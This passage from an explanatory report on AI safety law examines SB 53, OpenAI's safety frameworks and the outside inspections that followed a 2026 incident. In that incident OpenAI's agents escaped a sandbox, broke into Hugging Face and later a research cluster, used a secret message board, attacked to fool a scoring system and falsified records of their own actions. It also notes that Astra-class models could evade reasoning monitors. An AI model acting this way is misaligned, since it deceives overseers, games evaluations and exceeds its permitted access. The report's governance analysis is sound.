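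The researchers could still have a claim if they had also internally reported a qualifying danger or a suspected breach of law. They would have to show that this report contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. In their letter, they recall a culture in which they could raise concerns and disagree openly, but they don't identify a report that would meet the legal test.

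OpenAI's own policy promises more on paper, because it forbids retaliation for any good-faith safety concern, but the only outside authorities it lists are government bodies. It also classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of "non-approved communication channels" as misconduct. OpenAI has not said that it relied on those clauses. Still, depending on what the company had authorised, an employee could commit misconduct under one rule by discussing a model's weaknesses with an invited evaluator, even if another rule made that discussion part of their job.

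The federal bill, as introduced, protects reports to the government, to Congress and inside the company, so it probably would not have closed this gap either. In Europe, the researchers would have had to show that the conditions for going public applied. The Right to Warn letter had called for protected access to a suitable independent organisation, and an evaluator such as METR could fill that role if a law or contract assigned it.

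Until then, the best protection for someone in Korbak's position may be written permission specifying what they can share, with whom and through which channel. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also help the company by letting it punish a real leak without making other employees afraid to talk to the evaluators it had invited.

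## Whether laws and outside inspectors make internal rules binding

Until 2026, a frontier AI developer in the United States could ignore its own safety framework without breaking any law written for AI. The FTC might object if the company had lied about the framework, but no official could sue merely because staff had skipped a step. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets each large developer decide most of what goes into its framework but requires the developer to follow it.

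### The duties in SB 53

The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million:

- They must write, implement and publish a framework for their frontier models, according to the California Legislature's bill text. It has to address catastrophic risks, which the law defines by the same thresholds of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage as in its whistleblower rules.
- They must publish transparency reports, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. A report on a new model has to summarise the risk assessments the company made under its framework, and their results.
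- They may not make materially misleading statements about their compliance. A late amendment exempted statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.
- They must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours.
- They must send the same office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, which it keeps confidential.

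Only the state's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which lawmakers cut from $10 million shortly before the vote, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The fine alone will not deter a large developer, but a lawsuit that exposed its internal documents might.

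Suppose a company promises in its framework to give outside testers 30 days with every high-risk model before release, but gives them ten. Before 2026 this would have been an embarrassment, but now it is a violation, even if the model harms nobody. If the company had promised only to "consider outside testing as appropriate", giving testers ten days would break no rule.

### The incentive to promise less

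The law makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, which a company's lawyers will notice. A company can also revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project described the standard as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and then not breaking it or lying about it.

Some frameworks were vague before SB 53, so the law can't be the only cause. In a study published before the law took effect, Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had made companies' commitments less specific without a clear justification. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's statements by whether they require, encourage or merely allow an action, and concluded that it doesn't guarantee any mitigation.

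In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. The company kept the older Preparedness Framework for cases where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". Under the new document, OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and "may" seek advice from outside experts. OpenAI promises there not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not repeat the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law does not enforce its strictest promise. A court might disagree, because OpenAI also states in the new document that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices".

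Scott Singer and colleagues (2026) make the best defence of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They accept that the first frameworks will be imperfect. They argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may lock in the wrong methods, but that waiting for certainty leaves the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise. In return, companies must disclose their evidence, so governments can check their claims and write better rules later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had proposed this "trust but verify" approach before the law passed.

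On this view, California can still correct the vagueness. Singer and colleagues say the state has yet to decide how detailed frameworks should be. They also want it to expand its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. These gaps are large because the "verify" half of the bargain depends on filling them, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Some contributors have since taken jobs that give them an interest in the outcome, though this doesn't refute their argument. One writer went to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser went to OpenAI.

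### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. The February dispute was over whether OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for cybersecurity, without safeguards required by its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI argued that they were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI replied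 that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Ten months earlier, before the dispute over this model, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. That description is closer to the critics' reading, but it is a summary and may have left out a condition.

Even if OpenAI read its rule correctly, it had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, is mixed. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". That improvement doesn't mean the model had crossed the threshold, and it solved nothing in a separate test by the security company Irregular that required planning attacks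 in several stages.

OpenAI said that its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy tests. Given that uncertainty, adding the safeguards would have been the cautious choice, but the framework did not clearly specify whether they were required in cases of doubt.

OpenAI's interpretation of the rule is easier to defend than the timing of its explanation. It explained the rule in the same report that announced the model's results, so nobody outside the company could object before the release. The duty to follow a framework means little if a developer may settle every ambiguity in its own favour on launch day. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but nobody knows yet whether a California judge would interpret a safety framework that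 way.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers for Astra

The second allegation came in September, when the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for its June preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Frontier Governance Framework describes tiers from one to three and has four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would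 be $3 million.

OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements, but it did not say why the tiers were missing.

The framework's wording partly supports each side. It says that OpenAI reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk, records the results of its assessments in what California law calls transparency reports, and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It does not explicitly say that OpenAI will publish the tier itself, and OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".

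The allegation is also stronger for some categories than others:

- In cyber offence, the third tier uses almost the same definition as "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical, so readers could work out its tier.
- In harmful manipulation, the framework contains no table of tiers. It calls the company's approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.
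- In loss of control, the framework says that OpenAI currently estimates the risk, and it describes all three tiers. The Preparedness Framework has no matching assessment, according to The Midas Project, so its ratings can't fill the gap.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade the software that monitors their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. The second tier for loss of control covers the ability to "reliably evade detection", including by this kind of monitor. Astra might therefore belong in that tier or a higher one, depending on how reliably it could evade these monitors. The public can't tell whether OpenAI assigned Astra to a tier, or which one.

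An official could find out by asking OpenAI for the internal assessment. If OpenAI made one but left it out of the report, it failed to disclose it. If it made none, it may have skipped a step that its framework describes as part of deciding whether to release a model. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a decision on either of The Midas Project's allegations, so both remain unproven.

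### Why California did not have to hear about the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 also failed to reach the most serious known incident of its first year. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had no duty under the law to report it, because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. The definition covers four situations:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
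2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three. Some drafts would have counted certain incidents without any harm, but lawmakers narrowed those categories in late amendments. The fourth is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and outside investigators later found that some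 agents had falsified records of their own actions. That falsification could arguably fall within the definition if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The state disagreed, saying the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the law's author, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that his work was not finished. He told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, his earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

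Under a wider definition, the 15-day report would have informed officials but not necessarily the public, because it goes to a state office. Without a duty to report, officials depend on what companies volunteer. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack.

### The investigation by 15 states and OpenAI's request

Officials outside California turned to older laws. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including laws on consumer protection and data privacy. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), made several demands:

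- OpenAI must preserve documents in 11 categories, including records of earlier intrusions and of any complaints about weak safeguards.
- It must make sure that no employee suffers for protected whistleblowing or for reporting harmful conduct.
- It should stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it can show that it can run them safely.

The letter opened a review and contained no findings. Much of its evidence came from press reports. The demand for documents may matter most, because destroying them could bring court sanctions if a case followed. The requested halt had a drawback, because a company that stops testing its models' hacking ability loses one way to discover that a model has become dangerous. OpenAI instead resumed such work under tighter monitoring.

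Less than three weeks after the letter, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes two main requests. The changes would require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers or reaching confidential information, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development.

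The first request addresses the weakness that OpenAI's own attack had exposed. But OpenAI had already begun to pay for this kind of monitoring, so a legal duty would mainly have added costs for competitors that had not. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the rules could become a "moat" around established firms, but accepted that they might also be necessary. His objection is weaker as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In addition, monitoring helps the public only if someone outside the company learns of its findings, and the requests in Quiroz-Gutierrez's account did not include a lower threshold for reporting incidents to the state.

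### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other states have followed California's model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with California's SB 53 because all three centre on safety frameworks that companies must publish and implement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. These deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the law's definition, so the definitions deserve at least as much attention as the deadlines.

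The European Union has stronger enforcement powers than California. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks promise. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order safeguards and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

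The Commission also sees more of the rules than the public does. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the EU's code of practice. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. A company whose unreleased model breaks out of a test could argue that the Act did not yet apply, a gap similar to the one in California's law.

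### Who chooses the inspector

Even a regulator with strong powers needs someone to find out what happened. OpenAI has tried two forms of outside inspection, and the FTC's privacy orders provide an older example.

The first was an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the scope and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It also limited the investigators to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, although their private report had included more than 100. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

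Despite these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected the accepted explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, and most attacked to learn how to fool the scoring system. When the investigators complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. The investigators wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

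The outside investigators could not examine the questions most relevant to OpenAI's compliance. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's plans for repair, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* (2026). It also covered events only up to 13 July. No outsider investigated the next six days, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* recounts from the company's own report.

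An outside inspector who needs another invitation has a reason to be lenient, even without a fee. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI began its second attempt on 16 November 2026, when it announced that staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors". Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors' access is much more limited. They can see some internal models and training processes, but none can read the company's Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder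 of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

Under the terms described by Apollo Research, one of the assessors, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who can speak to assessors, and must be told before anyone else has a substantive conversation with them. This could defeat much of the purpose of outside assessment, because an employee worried about a launch might have the most useful information but could not share it without the company knowing first. Other staff may be especially reluctant to speak after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact, in a dispute about how he had communicated with outsiders.

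OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work, said the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The programme was only days old when critics judged it, so it may improve, but OpenAI controls whether it does.

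The assessors in FTC privacy cases differ mainly in their legal backing, as a comparison with Facebook's 2019 order shows.

| | METR's inquiry at OpenAI | OpenAI's embedded assessors | FTC assessor at Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | OpenAI | OpenAI | Facebook, with FTC approval |
| What the inspector may see | More than 1,000 records of agents' actions and reasoning; safeguards and repairs out of scope | Some internal models and training processes; pre-approved staff; no Slack | Evidence on the whole privacy programme, which the assessor must gather and test independently |
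| Who controls publication | The investigators publish, after OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI has a process for providing statements about what assessors learn informally | The assessor reports to the FTC; the public has seen heavily redacted findings |
| What makes the company cooperate | Its own decision | Its own decision | A binding order with penalties |

The FTC model gives an inspector the strongest position but gives the public the least information. METR published 91 pages just over a month after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, while the public waited about two years for the FTC's account of Facebook's first assessment under the new order. Legal backing also does not guarantee a thorough assessment, since PwC approved Facebook's privacy controls during the Cambridge Analytica affair. An AI law could combine the better features of both approaches by letting a regulator choose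 the inspector and define the scope, and by giving the inspector a right to publish after removing genuine security secrets.

### What enforces the White House accord

The US government chose a lighter arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor check whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports.

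The accord improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which nobody had a duty to monitor. A board that receives a critical audit can no longer say that it did not know about the problems. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the "morally binding" steps are voluntary. Trump said that he would name someone to oversee the accord and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". An overseer could embarrass a company that ignored its auditor, but could not punish it without legal authority from outside the accord.

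The FTC might have one such power. If a company told the public that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the agency could treat the statement as deceptive, as it has done with privacy policies. Its case would be much weaker if the company had hired an auditor for a narrow task and truthfully said so. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just signed it, told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with AI's risks was "still under discussion".
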